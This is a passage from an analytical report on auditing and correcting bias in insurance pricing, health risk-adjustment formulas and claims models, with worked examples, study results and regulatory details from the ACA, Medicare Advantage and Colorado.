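The American Council of Life Insurers presented its own version of a testing rule in June 2024, but Colorado has not adopted a testing rule. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing such tests in their reports for 2024 and 2025, but said it would expect a description in later years (*Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, 2025). The version reissued on June 10, 2026 extends the waiver to car and health insurers until the state adopts a testing rule, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The state's separate rule on how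 insurers govern their models remains in force.

### Results for 34 car insurers

Huang and Hooker tried their audit on car insurance quotes that ProPublica collected in Illinois and published in 2017. The data contain one quote from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 ZIP codes. Every quote is for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the ZIP codes, at least half the residents are not white. The average premium there was $482 a year, 35.5% more than the $356 elsewhere, although average claims costs were only 11.6% higher, according to the state's figures.

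All 34 insurers failed the test of conditional demographic parity after adjustment for those claims costs and for whether the ZIP code was in Chicago. The gaps ranged from 9% to 43% of the overall mean premium of $370, or $34 to $158 a year, compared with a tolerance of 5%, or $18.51. Even the interval for the smallest gap began at nearly 8%, still above the tolerance, so imprecise estimates do not explain the failures.

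The results depend on the 5% tolerance. Judged only by the 0.80 to 1.25 range for the ratio, 17 insurers would have passed, nine would have failed and eight would have had insufficient information, according to the intervals in the paper's full results.

In the proxy test, Huang and Hooker examined the state's claims cost figure, the only rating variable in the public data. All 34 insurers had a significant shift when the test included the covariance term, and none did without it. Of the 34, 16 also exceeded the 10% threshold. Huang and Hooker report these numbers inconsistently, writing in one passage that the correction made 17 insurers significant and in another that it identified 17. The company-by-company results support the counts of 34 and 16.

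The insurance industry had already objected to ProPublica's analysis, arguing that the state's average claims cost is an imperfect stand-in for each insurer's own estimate of risk. The criticism is fair, since the claims figures date from 2012 to 2014 and the quotes from 2017, and the regressions explained only 44% of the variation in prices on average. Some of the remaining variation may reflect risk that the public data do not show. But the state figure is an average across insurers, so unusual customers at one company cannot easily explain a gap found at all 34 companies.

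The results also describe neighbourhoods rather than individual drivers. A white driver in a mostly Black ZIP code counts as living in a minority area and gets the same quote as her neighbours. Huang and Hooker present the data as an illustration of their method and draw no conclusion about whether any insurer intended to discriminate.

### What would change for health premiums

For ACA individual and small-group plans, the law lists four accepted factors, so a test that accepts all four will find no gap between people in the same plan. The auditor can learn more by treating area as a suspected proxy and checking whether differences in premiums between areas match differences in the cost of care. This comparison can make an area's premium look too high if local claims are low because residents cannot reach a doctor.

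For larger employers, the auditor would compare quotes between employers according to the share of their workers who belong to each protected group. There are far fewer employers than drivers or ZIP codes, so many audits would probably end with insufficient information. The test by Kshirsagar and colleagues covered only 648 employers. Underwriters may also adjust quotes by hand, so the same profile may not always get the same price, though HC3 standard errors can allow for that.

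Choosing the accepted factors is harder for health insurance than for car insurance, because medical claims reflect access to care as well as illness. In the earlier pricing example, two equally ill workforces had premiums of $671 and $561. If the auditor accepts past claims and risk scores, they explain the whole gap. If she accepts only a direct measure of illness, the workforce that gets less care pays an unexplained $110 less. This would fail Huang and Hooker's test, because their tolerance applies in both directions, whereas Colorado's draft refers only to premiums that are at least 5% higher. For disability, accepting every diagnosis as a risk factor could remove most of the difference the auditor is trying to measure.

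In medically underwritten products, the auditor also has to test refusals. Rejected applicants pay no premium, so a test of premiums alone would leave out the people the insurer treated worst.

The 5% tolerance also needs rethinking for health insurance. In the Illinois data, 5% was less than $19 a year, but 5% of a $750 monthly health premium is $450 a year. A regulator could reasonably set a lower percentage or a limit in dollars. If the auditor has to estimate race from names and addresses, the measured gap can also be too large or too small, even when its standard error is correct.

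### How many health insurers test for bias

Most large health insurers say they test their models for bias. In the NAIC survey, 63 of 84 companies (75%) said they test outcomes, and 59 (70%) said they test the data used for modelling. The same number said they audit their models, and 53 said they document unfair discrimination.

Humphreys lists the measures that companies named, including disparate impact, demographic parity and equalized odds, but gives no tolerances or results, so we cannot tell how demanding the tests are. Equalized odds suits a model that detects an illness, because it compares error rates among people with the same outcome. Baumann and Loi argue that it makes little sense for premiums, because it would compare people who turned out to have the same claims, whereas the purpose of insurance is to share the cost of claims among people who could not know in advance who would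 fall ill.

Few of these tests are likely to have examined a premium, because no company reported using AI in production to calculate rating factors.

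## Correcting a pricing model that fails

When a premium fails a fairness test, the insurer can change the data, the variables, the way it trains the model, or the final price. It makes sense to try these in that order, because bad data will distort every later correction. The results differ in the two-area example, where members of group A cost $400 a month each and members of group B cost $600. Pricing by area alone gives $560 in the mostly-B area and $440 in the mostly-A area.

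### Repairing the data

An insurer should start by fixing plain errors in its data, such as out-of-date addresses and prescription histories that belong to someone else. To find them, it needs evidence from outside the model for each group, such as members' own answers. Fixing these errors usually makes predictions more accurate, so the insurer rarely has to trade accuracy for fairness.

Better data can raise the price for people whose illnesses were missing from it. In the earlier pricing example, a workforce with many unrecorded illnesses had a risk score of 0.95 and paid $561 per member per month. If the insurer filled in the missing diagnoses and the score increased to 1.10, the premium would rise to $614, even if the workers kept using as little care as before.

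Some repairs work by altering correct data. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, from December 2025, tests two of them on car insurance policies, with sex as the protected attribute. One subtracts the average for a person's sex from each of that person's other characteristics. The other replaces each person's claims with the midpoint between the actual amount and an estimate from similar people of the opposite sex. Both require knowing the sex of everyone in the training data.

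The subtraction also requires the sex of each new customer, because a man and a woman of the same age get different adjusted ages. Two customers who differ only in sex could therefore get different prices, although the paper describes the resulting predictions as gender-free.

### Dropping or recalibrating a variable

If the audit shows that a variable predicts cost only because it reveals group membership, the insurer can drop it. Without the area column, everyone in the example pays $500.

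Most useful variables also carry information about cost. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of diabetes, which predicts medical costs directly but can also act as a proxy for race if it is more common in some racial groups. Dropping it would remove the information about cost as well as the information about race.

Recalibrating keeps the variable but changes its weight. Suppose hospital prices add $50 a month to everyone's costs in the mostly-B area. A model that uses only the area now sets prices of $610 there and $440 in the other area, a difference of $170. If the insurer fits costs to both area and group, the coefficient on area is only $50. The insurer can then use that coefficient to set prices, charging $550 in the mostly-B area and $500 in the other.

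Group B still pays $30 more than group A on average after this correction, because more of its members live near the expensive hospitals. A regulator who accepts area as a risk factor would allow that gap. The insurer needs to know the group membership of the people in its training data, but it can quote a price to a new customer from the area alone.

### Constraining the model during training

The insurer can also penalize unfair predictions while it trains the model. The training program then minimizes

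prediction error + λ × unfairness

where λ sets the weight on fairness. At zero, only accuracy counts. As λ rises, the groups' predictions become more alike, usually at some cost in accuracy.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) presents a penalty that covers several protected attributes at once. Correcting for each attribute separately can leave gaps between groups defined by more than one attribute. For example, if Black women and white men pay $550 while Black men and white women pay $450, and the four groups are equal in size, the average is $500 for each race and each sex. The penalty therefore applies to any statistical link between the predictions and the combination of attributes.

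They tested the penalty on 100,000 car insurance policies, treating sex and region as protected. It reduced a measure of the differences between subgroups' average predictions from 0.0808 to 0.0062, while the prediction error rose by 0.8%, from 0.5450 to 0.5494. The penalty worked less well for small subgroups. In a second test, on criminal defendants, the training data had only about 5,000 people, and gaps remained among the youngest and oldest members of some subgroups.

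This penalty pushes premiums toward demographic parity, so it also reduces differences that come from real costs. With a high enough λ, people in both areas in the hospital example would pay about $525, and premiums would no longer reflect the $50 difference in hospital prices. Constraints can also have other aims, such as raising risk adjustment payments for a group whose costs the formula underpredicts.

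### Averaging the group out of the final price

Lindholm and colleagues' method leaves the cost model alone and corrects the price afterwards. The insurer first estimates costs with the protected attribute included. A model that merely leaves out the attribute weights each group's expected cost by Pr(g | X), the probability that a person belongs to group g given everything else the insurer knows, X. Lindholm and colleagues replace that probability with the group's share of the whole portfolio:

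Σ E[Y | X, g] × Pr(g)

In the original two-area example, half of all members belong to each group, so the price in both areas is

0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $400 = $500

The method gives the same prices as recalibration in the hospital example, but it also works with a neural network, which has no single coefficient to change.

The corrected price depends on the mix of groups among the insurer's members, which differs between insurers, as Lindholm and colleagues note in a separate paper. A competitor with identical costs but only 30% of its members in group B would charge $460.

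The method removes a proxy effect whichever group the effect harms. Lindholm and colleagues simulated a health insurance portfolio of 100,000 people in which women had higher costs and made up 80% of smokers. When they dropped sex from the model, smokers paid extra for birth-related costs. Averaging out sex removed that charge. If most smokers were men, dropping sex would hide part of the cost of smoking, and the correction would raise smokers' premiums.

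There is some evidence of the problem in real data. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes a car insurance portfolio in which standard models would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than they would pay if ethnicity had no influence on prices.

The method cannot handle a characteristic that occurs in only one group. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. The insurer has no data on what men with that degree would cost, so it has to drop the variable or make an assumption it cannot check. A maternity code poses the same problem in health insurance.

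### When the corrected prices do not add up

In the two-area example, the insurer still collects $500 per person after the correction because belonging to group B adds the same $200 in both areas. If the difference between groups varies with the other characteristics, the corrected premiums can bring in too much or too little.

Lindholm and colleagues give an example using an invented health portfolio with 112 claims. Women make up 85% of smokers but 45% of all members, and the difference between women's and men's claim rates is larger among smokers. Averaging out sex lowers the expected claim rate for smokers from 0.229 to 0.200 and raises it for non-smokers from 0.176 to 0.184. The corrected prices cover only 110.77 claims, a shortfall of 1.1%.

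The insurer can add the same amount to every premium, raise every premium by the same percentage, or change the weights used in the average. In this example, giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of 44.8% closes the gap. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) treats the portfolio's own mix as the most natural choice of weights, but allows other weights that balance income. In the simulated portfolio of 100,000 people, the shortfall was only about 0.2%.

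Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, avoid the problem by keeping expected costs fixed for each combination of permitted characteristics. They change the probabilities of different losses until a small change in the protected attribute no longer affects the premium. In a simulated car insurance portfolio of 500,000 records, this reduced the premium's total sensitivity to sex and marital status from 3.07 to zero. Correcting for sex alone raised the sensitivity to marital status from 1.39 to 1.65.

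An exact solution does not always exist, particularly with many protected attributes. Miao and Pesenti's alternative corrects for each attribute separately and then combines the results, which left a total sensitivity of 1.64. Even an exact solution would not help in the two-area example. The method holds expected cost fixed, so if the premium equals expected cost, the areas still pay $560 and $440. The method can change only what the insurer charges on top of expected cost, such as an allowance for very large claims.

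### What the corrections cost in accuracy

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* compares several corrections on the same 100,000 car insurance policies that Lee and colleagues used. It proposes combining the two data repairs described above. A search algorithm produces a set of models in which no model can improve on one measure without getting worse on another. The measures are accuracy, equal averages, similar prices for similar people, and whether a customer's price would change if only their sex changed. The researchers then choose a model by weighting the first three measures at 30% each and the last at 10%.

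The table compares the prediction error of each model built from many decision trees with that of a model that explicitly uses sex as an input.

| Method | Increase in prediction error | Women's average premium as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|
| Use sex openly | – | 74% |
| Drop sex | 0.7% | 89% |
| Subtract group averages from the variables | 1.5% | 95% |
| Adjust the claims | 0.8% | 89% |
| Average sex out of the final price | 0.5% | 88% |
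| Align men's and women's price distributions | 0.5% | 89% |
| Combine the two data repairs | 0.8% | 94% |

Small differences in this table mean little. In theory, no price that ignores sex can predict costs better than a well-fitted model trained without it. Averaging sex out still gave a smaller error here, probably because of chance or imperfect training.

Accuracy can also fall only slightly when what people pay changes a lot. Most of the error in predicting one person's claims comes from luck, which no model can remove. Suppose monthly claims typically differ from the prediction by $2,000. Moving everyone's premium $60 away from expected cost, as the correction does in the two-area example, would increase the error by less than 0.05%. An insurer should therefore report the change in premium for each group and area alongside accuracy.

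### Why the insurer needs the attribute it wants to remove

An insurer that knows only that care costs $560 in one area and $440 in another cannot tell whether the difference comes from group membership or hospital prices. The appropriate premiums depend on which explanation is right. To find out, the insurer has to compare the two groups' costs within each area, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. A ban on collecting protected attributes can therefore prevent an insurer from removing their influence on premiums.

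Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that customers may find an insurer's questions about religion or sexual orientation intrusive, and that some may not answer truthfully. If the answers are incomplete, some proxy discrimination may remain.

*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026; first posted in April 2025) offers a way to correct prices without the insurer seeing anyone's protected attribute. The insurer sends claims and permitted characteristics to a trusted third party, which holds a deliberately scrambled version of the attribute. The third party estimates costs for each group, averages them across groups and returns the prices.

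Suppose a computer records each member's true group with a probability of 90% and the other group with a probability of 10%. Nobody can be sure of a person's group from the record. If the groups are equal in size, people recorded as B cost $580 on average and people recorded as A cost $420. Scrambling has reduced the gap from $200 to $160. If π is the probability of a true record,

recorded gap = (2π − 1) × true gap

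so the third party divides $160 by 0.8 and recovers the $200.

The third party may not know π, for instance when the errors come from data collection. It calculates a gap of $229 if it assumes 85% and $178 if it assumes 95%. Guessing too low does more damage, and Zhang and colleagues found the same in their tests. They propose estimating π from people whose group is certain. A birth claim might reveal a member's sex, but few records would establish race as reliably.

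Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,338 health insurance records from a machine-learning textbook, with sex as the protected attribute. Prediction error generally rose as they added noise. Their estimates of π from the data were too low at all three noise levels they tried. This is the only method described here and published since 2025 that its developers tested on health insurance data, but results from a small teaching dataset are weak evidence of how it would perform on an insurer's claims.

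The method also assumes that errors in the recorded group are unrelated to people's costs and other characteristics. Deliberate scrambling meets that condition, but BIFSG's race estimates do not, because their errors depend on where people live.

### How competition and price optimization can undo a correction

After the correction, residents of both areas in the two-area example pay $500. That is $60 less than the average cost of care per person in the mostly-B area ($560) and $60 more than in the mostly-A area ($440). A rival that still prices by area could offer residents of the mostly-A area $450.

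If half of the mostly-A area's residents accept, the average cost of the remaining members rises to $520 and the insurer loses $20 a month on each of them. Group B now makes up 60% of the portfolio, so the recalculated corrected price is also $520. That increase gives the remaining residents of the mostly-A area another reason to leave. If they all leave, the price reaches $560, and people in the mostly-B area pay what they paid before the correction. A rule that binds every insurer would stop rivals from undercutting in this way, but larger employers could still opt out by self-funding.

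*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* compares corrected prices with customers' actual claims to look for signs of this risk. In models built from decision trees, the largest price cuts tended to go to customers with higher claims, while simpler regression models tended to do the opposite. This shows whom the new prices might attract, but the researchers did not observe anyone changing insurer.

An insurer can also undo a correction through price optimization, which means adjusting prices based on how customers are likely to respond. Suppose people in the mostly-B area have fewer insurers to choose from. The insurer adds 10% to the corrected $500 there and 2% in the other area, so the premiums are $550 and $510. Group B now pays $24 more on average than group A, although the cost model is unchanged.

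Huang and Hooker cite two 2025 studies that found that demand responses and price optimization can undo fairness built into a cost model, so they test the premiums offered to customers. They also cite research suggesting that companies may invest less in accuracy when they expect a rule requiring equal outcomes.

The ACA's rating limits leave little room for such markups between people in the same individual or small-group plan. The risk is greater in quotes for larger employers and in stop-loss insurance.

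### When to test again

A model that passed after correction can fail later even if its code doesn't change. Lee and colleagues point out that when an insurer balances its predictions against total claims, the balance holds for future customers only if their mix of risk factors matches the training data. In the two-area example, the corrected price rises by $2 for each percentage point that group B's share of the portfolio grows. An insurer that wanted to keep the error below $5 would have to recalculate whenever that share moved by 2.5 points.

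| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| The insurer retrains the model or adds a variable | Price gaps and proxy effects, including gaps where protected attributes overlap |
| A supplier changes its data or risk score | Accuracy for each group, then premiums with the old and new versions |
| Many members join or leave, or one area's share shifts | The weights in the corrected price, total income, and who is leaving |
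| New drugs, hospital contracts or benefits change costs | Whether predicted costs still match claims in each group |
| The insurer changes its markups, discounts or underwriting rules | The final quotes, even if the cost model is the same |
| The insurer gets better data on race or changes how it estimates race | The original gap and the correction, using the new data |
| A regulator changes the accepted factors or the tolerance | The whole audit, under the new standard |

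The insurer should also repeat the test before each annual renewal, because slow changes may never trigger a review. For an employer plan, the test should include quotes that employers turned down.

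## Correcting risk adjustment for groups whose costs are underpredicted

An insurer can correct its own pricing model, but the government writes the formula that determines its risk adjustment payments. If that formula underpredicts a group's costs, the insurer loses money on the group no matter how fair its own models are.

### From a diagnosis to a payment

In the ACA's individual and small-group markets, each member's risk score is the sum of factors for age and sex, diagnoses and certain drugs. CMS groups thousands of diagnosis codes into broader condition categories. The factors also vary by the plan's coverage level, from bronze to platinum, because insurers pay a larger share of the bills in more generous plans. The factors in CMS's *2026 Benefit Year Final HHS Risk Adjustment Model Coefficients* (2025) give these scores for a 52-year-old woman in a silver plan.

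| What her record shows | Risk score |
|---|---|
| No diabetes code and no diabetes drug | 0.305 |
| Diabetes code, with no drug or only metformin | 0.447 |
| Diabetes code and another non-insulin drug | 0.941 |
| Diabetes code and insulin | 1.968 |

CMS averages the scores of a plan's members and compares the result with the state average. The full formula also takes account of the plan's benefits, local costs and the effect of cost-sharing on the use of care, according to CMS. For plans that differ only in their members' risk, the monthly payment per member is

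0.86 × average premium × (plan's score / state average − 1)

The 0.86 factor excludes 14% of the premium for administrative costs that do not vary with claims, according to CMS's *Summary Report on Individual and Small Group Market Risk Adjustment Transfers* (2026). If the average premium is $750 and a plan's score is 10% above the state average, the plan receives about $65 per member per month, funded by plans with below-average scores. In 2025, these transfers amounted to 11.0% of premiums in the individual market and 3.9% in the small-group market.

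In Medicare Advantage, the federal government pays the insurer, and the diagnoses come from the year before. Final payments for 2026 use diagnoses from 2025, according to Shapiro (2025), in *Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information*. With the adjustments in CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2025), the monthly payment for a member is

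base rate × (raw score / 1.067) × (1 − 0.059)

The base rate depends on the insurer's bid and on local Medicare spending. Dividing by 1.067 offsets growth over time in the average score in traditional Medicare (CMS, *2026 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*, 2025). CMS reduces scores by 5.9%, the smallest reduction the law allows, because private plans record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare does. With a base rate of $1,000, the insurer receives $1,058 a month for a member with a raw score of 1.20. One more diagnosis worth 0.20 would add $176 a month, or about $2,100 a year.

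For 2027, CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) raises the divisor to 1.079 and keeps the 5.9% reduction. The formula still weights each disease using 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending. CMS had proposed using data from 2023 and 2024 but decided to give insurers more time, according to its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026). If treatment for a disease has become relatively more expensive since 2019, the formula will pay too little for people who have it.

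### Why underprediction matters when premiums cannot vary

Suppose people with a mental illness cost $10,000 a year on average and the formula predicts $8,000. Researchers measure the gap in two ways. Net compensation is the average prediction minus the average cost:

Σ (Ŷᵢ − Yᵢ) / n = −$2,000

The predictive ratio is total predicted cost divided by total actual cost:

Σ Ŷᵢ / Σ Yᵢ = 0.8

Here Ŷᵢ is the predicted cost of person i, Yᵢ is the actual cost, and n is the number of people in the group. Net compensation comes closer than the ratio to what an insurer cares about, because a ratio of 0.8 for people who cost $500 a year means a loss of only $100 each.

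The insurer may not refuse these members or charge them more, but it can make its plan less attractive to them. *Limitations of P-Values and R2 for Stepwise Regression Building* (Rose and McGuire, 2018) describes plans that contract with few mental health clinicians, pay them too little to attract more, or cover psychiatric drugs poorly. The incentive also affects insurers with no wish to exclude anyone. An insurer that offers better mental health care than its rivals will attract more people with mental illness and lose $2,000 on each.

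### How a common measure of accuracy hides the problem

Developers usually judge a payment formula by R², the share of the variation in people's spending that it explains. Rose and McGuire used the records of 4 million privately insured people to show that this can be misleading. A formula with age, sex and 75 condition categories underpaid insurers for people with a mental health or substance use disorder by an average of $2,822 per person, a quarter of what their care cost.

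Adding two categories for mental illness reduced the shortfall by 31%, while R² rose by only 2%. Adding two more for substance use reduced it by another 11% but left R² unchanged, so a developer seeking the highest R² with the fewest variables would have omitted the substance use categories. Judging a formula only by one group's shortfall can also mislead. When Rose and McGuire removed the categories for kidney disease, the shortfall for mental illness and substance use shrank by 2%, but R² fell by 18% and the formula no longer accounted for kidney patients' illness.

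Part of the shortfall came from diagnoses that the formula left out. In this sample, 13.8% of people had a code for a mental health or substance use disorder, but only 2.6% had one that fell into the four categories. For about four in five people in the group, the recorded diagnosis therefore had no effect on the payment.

### Forcing predictions to match a group's costs

Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, tried to correct the shortfall while fitting the formula. They took a random sample of 100,000 privately insured adults and predicted their 2016 spending from age, sex and 2015 diagnoses in 62 categories. In this sample too, 13.8% had a mental health or substance use disorder. Their spending averaged $11,520, compared with $5,880 for everyone else. Equal average payments would therefore have been unfair to both groups, so Zink and Rose compared the groups'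 prediction errors instead.

Ordinary regression finds the factors that minimize the sum of squared errors, Σ (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)². The constrained version minimizes the same sum, but only among factors that make the group's average prediction equal to its average cost. Other versions apply the constraint partially, or add a penalty that grows with the group's shortfall or with the difference between the two groups' errors.

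| Method | R² | Net compensation, group | Predictive ratio, group | Net compensation, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 12.9% | −$1,872 | 0.837 | $293 |
| Penalty on the difference in errors | 12.8% | −$1,208 | 0.895 | $188 |
| Partial constraint | 12.6% | −$411 | 0.964 | $62 |
| Penalty on the group's shortfall | 12.5% | −$232 | 0.980 | $34 |
| Full constraint | 12.4% | −$46 | 0.996 | $4 |

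The full constraint left a gap of $46 because Zink and Rose tested each formula on people whose data they had not used to fit it. The constraint removed 98% of the shortfall and lowered R² by half a percentage point, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff.

However, the group average does not show which members bring in the extra money. The formula still could not recognize most of these people, so it raised the payments for those it could, increasing the factor for schizophrenia by 180%. In the extreme case, if the whole correction went to the 19% of the group with a recognized disorder, insurers would receive about $9,700 more for each of them and be as underpaid as before for the rest. An insurer could then gain by attracting people with schizophrenia while still avoiding people whose anxiety disorder the formula does not recognize.

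The constraint also did badly in simulations. Zink and Rose invented a population of 100,000, 6% of whom belonged to a protected group, and fitted formulas that did not fully capture how costs arose. The table gives results for samples of 1,000 people, with net compensation in invented units of cost. A negative R² means the formula predicted costs less accurately than predicting the average cost for everyone. The light penalty applies to the group's shortfall, at the strength Zink and Rose suggest as a general guideline.

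| How the formula fell short | Ordinary regression | Full constraint | Light penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex costs, one factor missing | R² 10.4%, net −298 | R² −8.8%, net −15 | R² 9.1%, net −227 |
| Simpler costs, interactions missing | R² 56.0%, net −43 | R² −33.5%, net −1 | R² 54.4%, net −37 |
| Simpler costs, several factors missing | R² 44.0%, net −52 | R² −582.7%, net −5 | R² 43.5%, net −51 |

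The constraint nearly closed the gap each time, but it made predictions for individuals much worse. Official formulas use far more data, which should help, yet even with samples of 10,000 the constraint reduced R² by more than a tenth in the main simulations. Zink and Rose conclude that the penalty balanced accuracy and fairness well. But at the suggested strength, it removed only 24%, 14% and 2% of the shortfall in these three tests. A regulator would need to test any such method on its own data and check the errors within the group as well as the average error.

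### Finding underpaid groups that nobody has named

A constraint helps only the groups that someone thought to include, and well-organized patient groups are more likely to get attention. Zink and Rose (2021), in *Identifying Undercompensated Groups Defined by Multiple Attributes in Risk Adjustment*, therefore developed a way to search for underpaid groups:

1. Fit the payment formula, allowing for cost differences between areas, and calculate each person's error.
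2. Train 1,000 decision trees to predict that error from age band, sex and 12 chronic conditions. Each tree splits people repeatedly, for example by heart disease and then by asthma, until it reaches a final set of groups.
3. Collect the groups from all the trees and average the error for each.
4. Keep only groups that appear in at least 1% of the trees in each of three years.

They applied this to the 2019 ACA formula, using data on a million privately insured adults for each year from 2016 to 2018. Most individual conditions had average shortfalls of about $1,500 to $5,000. The most underpaid combinations of conditions had shortfalls of $10,000 to $29,600, and typically included asthma, heart disease, arthritis or mental illness. People with asthma, heart disease and a mental health or substance use disorder were underpaid by up to $12,000, more than the sum of the shortfalls for the three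 conditions. Healthy groups were overpaid, but by less than $1,000 each. The same search found no group that was consistently underpaid under Medicare's formula.

The ACA formula for 2026 adjusts for having several illnesses, but it probably misses many combinations. CMS raises a person's score based on their number of conditions only if at least one is on a list of severe illnesses, such as sepsis, so asthma, heart failure and depression together do not qualify. One remedy is to add more combinations to the formula, but Zink and Rose report that attempts in Germany and the Netherlands had mixed results and sometimes hurt other groups.

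The search can find only groups that the data describe. The data did not include race, income or housing, so the search could not show whether the formula underpaid for Black members or for people without a stable home.

### Whether to add race, disability or social risk

Adding a variable for a group makes the group's average payment match its average cost. Whether that helps depends on why the formula was wrong. If members of the group need expensive care that their diagnosis codes don't capture, the variable directs money to them. If they cost less because they can't get care, the variable cuts the payment for them and builds the past shortage of care into the formula.

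Suppose groups A and B are equally large and equally ill, with the same recorded diagnoses. A costs $10,000 per person. B has fewer clinics nearby and costs $8,000 per person.

| Formula | Payment for A | Payment for B | Net compensation, A | Net compensation, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses only | $9,000 | $9,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Diagnoses and group | $10,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |

The formula that includes the group variable has perfect net compensation and a predictive ratio of 1 for everyone. But an insurer that started giving B the same care as A would lose $2,000 on each member of B. The formula without the group variable pays equally for equal illness and makes B profitable. This gives the insurer a reason to enrol B's members but doesn't require it to spend the extra $1,000 on their care. If B's illnesses are also missing from the records, even this formula will pay less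 for B.

Adding social variables to a risk-adjustment formula could lower payments for disadvantaged groups in the United States. In the 2019 hospital study, Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so including race in a formula fitted to those data would probably have reduced payments for Black patients. Optum's study of Medicare members found a similar pattern in the most deprived areas, where a neighbourhood index could have the same effect.

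Drug factors raise a similar problem, even though they aren't based on group membership. In a silver plan, an HIV diagnosis adds 0.054 to an adult's risk score, but 7.173 if the person also collects HIV drugs. The difference reflects the price of the drugs and gives insurers a reason to get patients treated. But it also means the formula adds almost nothing for a person with HIV who can't get to a clinic, even though reaching that person might require extra spending.

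Some recent changes have moved money towards groups with higher costs. For 2025, CMS recalculated the factors for American Indians and Alaska Natives in plans with little or no cost-sharing, because the formula had underpredicted their spending. The adjustment depends on the type of plan, so CMS did not need to add race to the formula. According to CMS (2026), the ACA formula now also includes more codes for sickle cell disease, which mostly affects Black people in the United States, and separates two categories that used to be paid at the same rate. Their 2026 factors for silver plans are still almost identical, at 1.548 and 1.537.

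Medicare's formula already includes Medicaid enrollment as a marker of poverty. Shapiro lists separate payment categories for people with full, partial or no Medicaid benefits. For disability, Medicare adds a frailty adjustment, based on difficulty with everyday tasks such as bathing, for certain plans that serve frail people or people who also have Medicaid, but not for ordinary Medicare Advantage plans.

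Adjusting the training data can avoid treating past spending as the right amount. Zink and Rose describe earlier work in which Bergquist and colleagues moved money to underpaid groups in the data before fitting the formula. Doing this for mental illness and substance use also improved payments for most of the other groups they checked, and only people with heart disease did slightly worse. The same approach could set group B's target at $10,000, the cost of the care its members need. Somebody would have to choose that figure, and in the ACA markets, where insurers pay each other, the money would have to come from plans with other members.

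Adding a variable is therefore easier to defend for a group with unusually high costs than for one that gets too little care. In the second case, a regulator should first estimate what adequate care would cost, and pair any extra payment with a check that members receive that care. Zink and Rose also suggest a rule outside the formula that would require insurers to provide adequate cover for the conditions they have most reason to avoid.

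### Insurers' models for finding diagnoses

Because a diagnosis can raise the payment an insurer receives, insurers search for diagnoses missing from their claims. A model might flag a member who fills insulin prescriptions but has no diabetes code. A coder then reads her medical chart, or a clinician visits her at home, and the insurer submits the diagnosis if the evidence supports it. This can lead to treatment for someone whose illness went unrecorded, but the insurer can also be paid for an illness that is never treated.

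CMS expected coding changes to raise Medicare Advantage risk scores by 2.10% in 2026 and expects them to raise scores by another 2.50% in 2027. These figures cover all coding, so they don't show how much of the increase comes from AI. In the ACA markets, an insurer that finds more diagnoses gets the extra money from its competitors instead of the government.

The gains may be uneven. A model that reads charts has little data on members who rarely see a doctor, but the 5.9% reduction in Medicare Advantage applies to everyone. Suppose two groups are equally ill and each member costs $1,000 a month, which is also what the formula would pay before the reduction. The insurer's model raises the scores of group A by 10% and finds nothing new in group B. After the reduction, the insurer receives $1,035 for each member of A and $941 for each member of B, so the model has made A profitable but left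 B unprofitable.

From 2027, Medicare will stop counting diagnoses that insurers add from a chart without linking them to a particular visit, except for members who switch insurers. CMS expects this to lower payments by 1.53% on average, or roughly $8 billion judging by its other figures. AHIP (2026), the health insurers' trade group, supported limits on these diagnoses but objected to the combined effect of CMS's proposed payment changes.

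Medicare will also stop counting diagnoses from audio-only appointments. The average effect is 0%, but the loss could be larger for members who have no video connection and see their doctor mainly by phone. An insurer can check this by comparing what share of each group's diagnoses comes only from phone appointments.

A November 2026 proposal would change the audits of Medicare Advantage diagnoses, and CMS estimates that the change could recover about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). These audits look for codes that the medical record does not support, so they do little for members whose illnesses were never recorded. The payment formula could also rely less on insurers' codes. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026)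 cites a 2025 article on using patients' answers to health surveys in the formula. This would weaken the incentive to add codes and might detect poor health in people who seldom see a doctor.

An insurer that wants to test its diagnosis-finding model should have coders review a random sample of charts from each group, including members the model did not flag. The coders should count unsupported diagnoses as well as missing ones, because a model that only adds codes will raise payments even when it is wrong. For members whose diagnosis the model found, the insurer can then check whether treatment followed within a year and whether the treatment rate was similar across groups.

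## Checking fraud detection and claims review for group differences

When an insurer uses a model to check bills and treatment requests, a mistake can force a doctor to repay money or leave a patient without treatment. The insurer usually learns the truth only about cases it examines closely, so its records are an unreliable guide to its mistakes.

### How a fraud model learns from past investigations

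A fraud model learns from data such as a doctor's claims per day and share of long consultations. Each doctor's label in the training data is often whether an investigation found fraud. A doctor who was never investigated gets the same label as one who was investigated and cleared, so the model learns partly which doctors commit fraud and partly which doctors investigators chose to examine.

Suppose an insurer deals with two groups of 1,000 doctors each, and 100 doctors in each group commit fraud. The insurer investigates 10% of group A and 20% of group B, chosen at random within each group, and its findings are always correct.

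| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who commit fraud | 100 | 100 |
| Doctors investigated | 100 | 200 |
| Fraud cases found | 10 | 20 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 1% | 2% |
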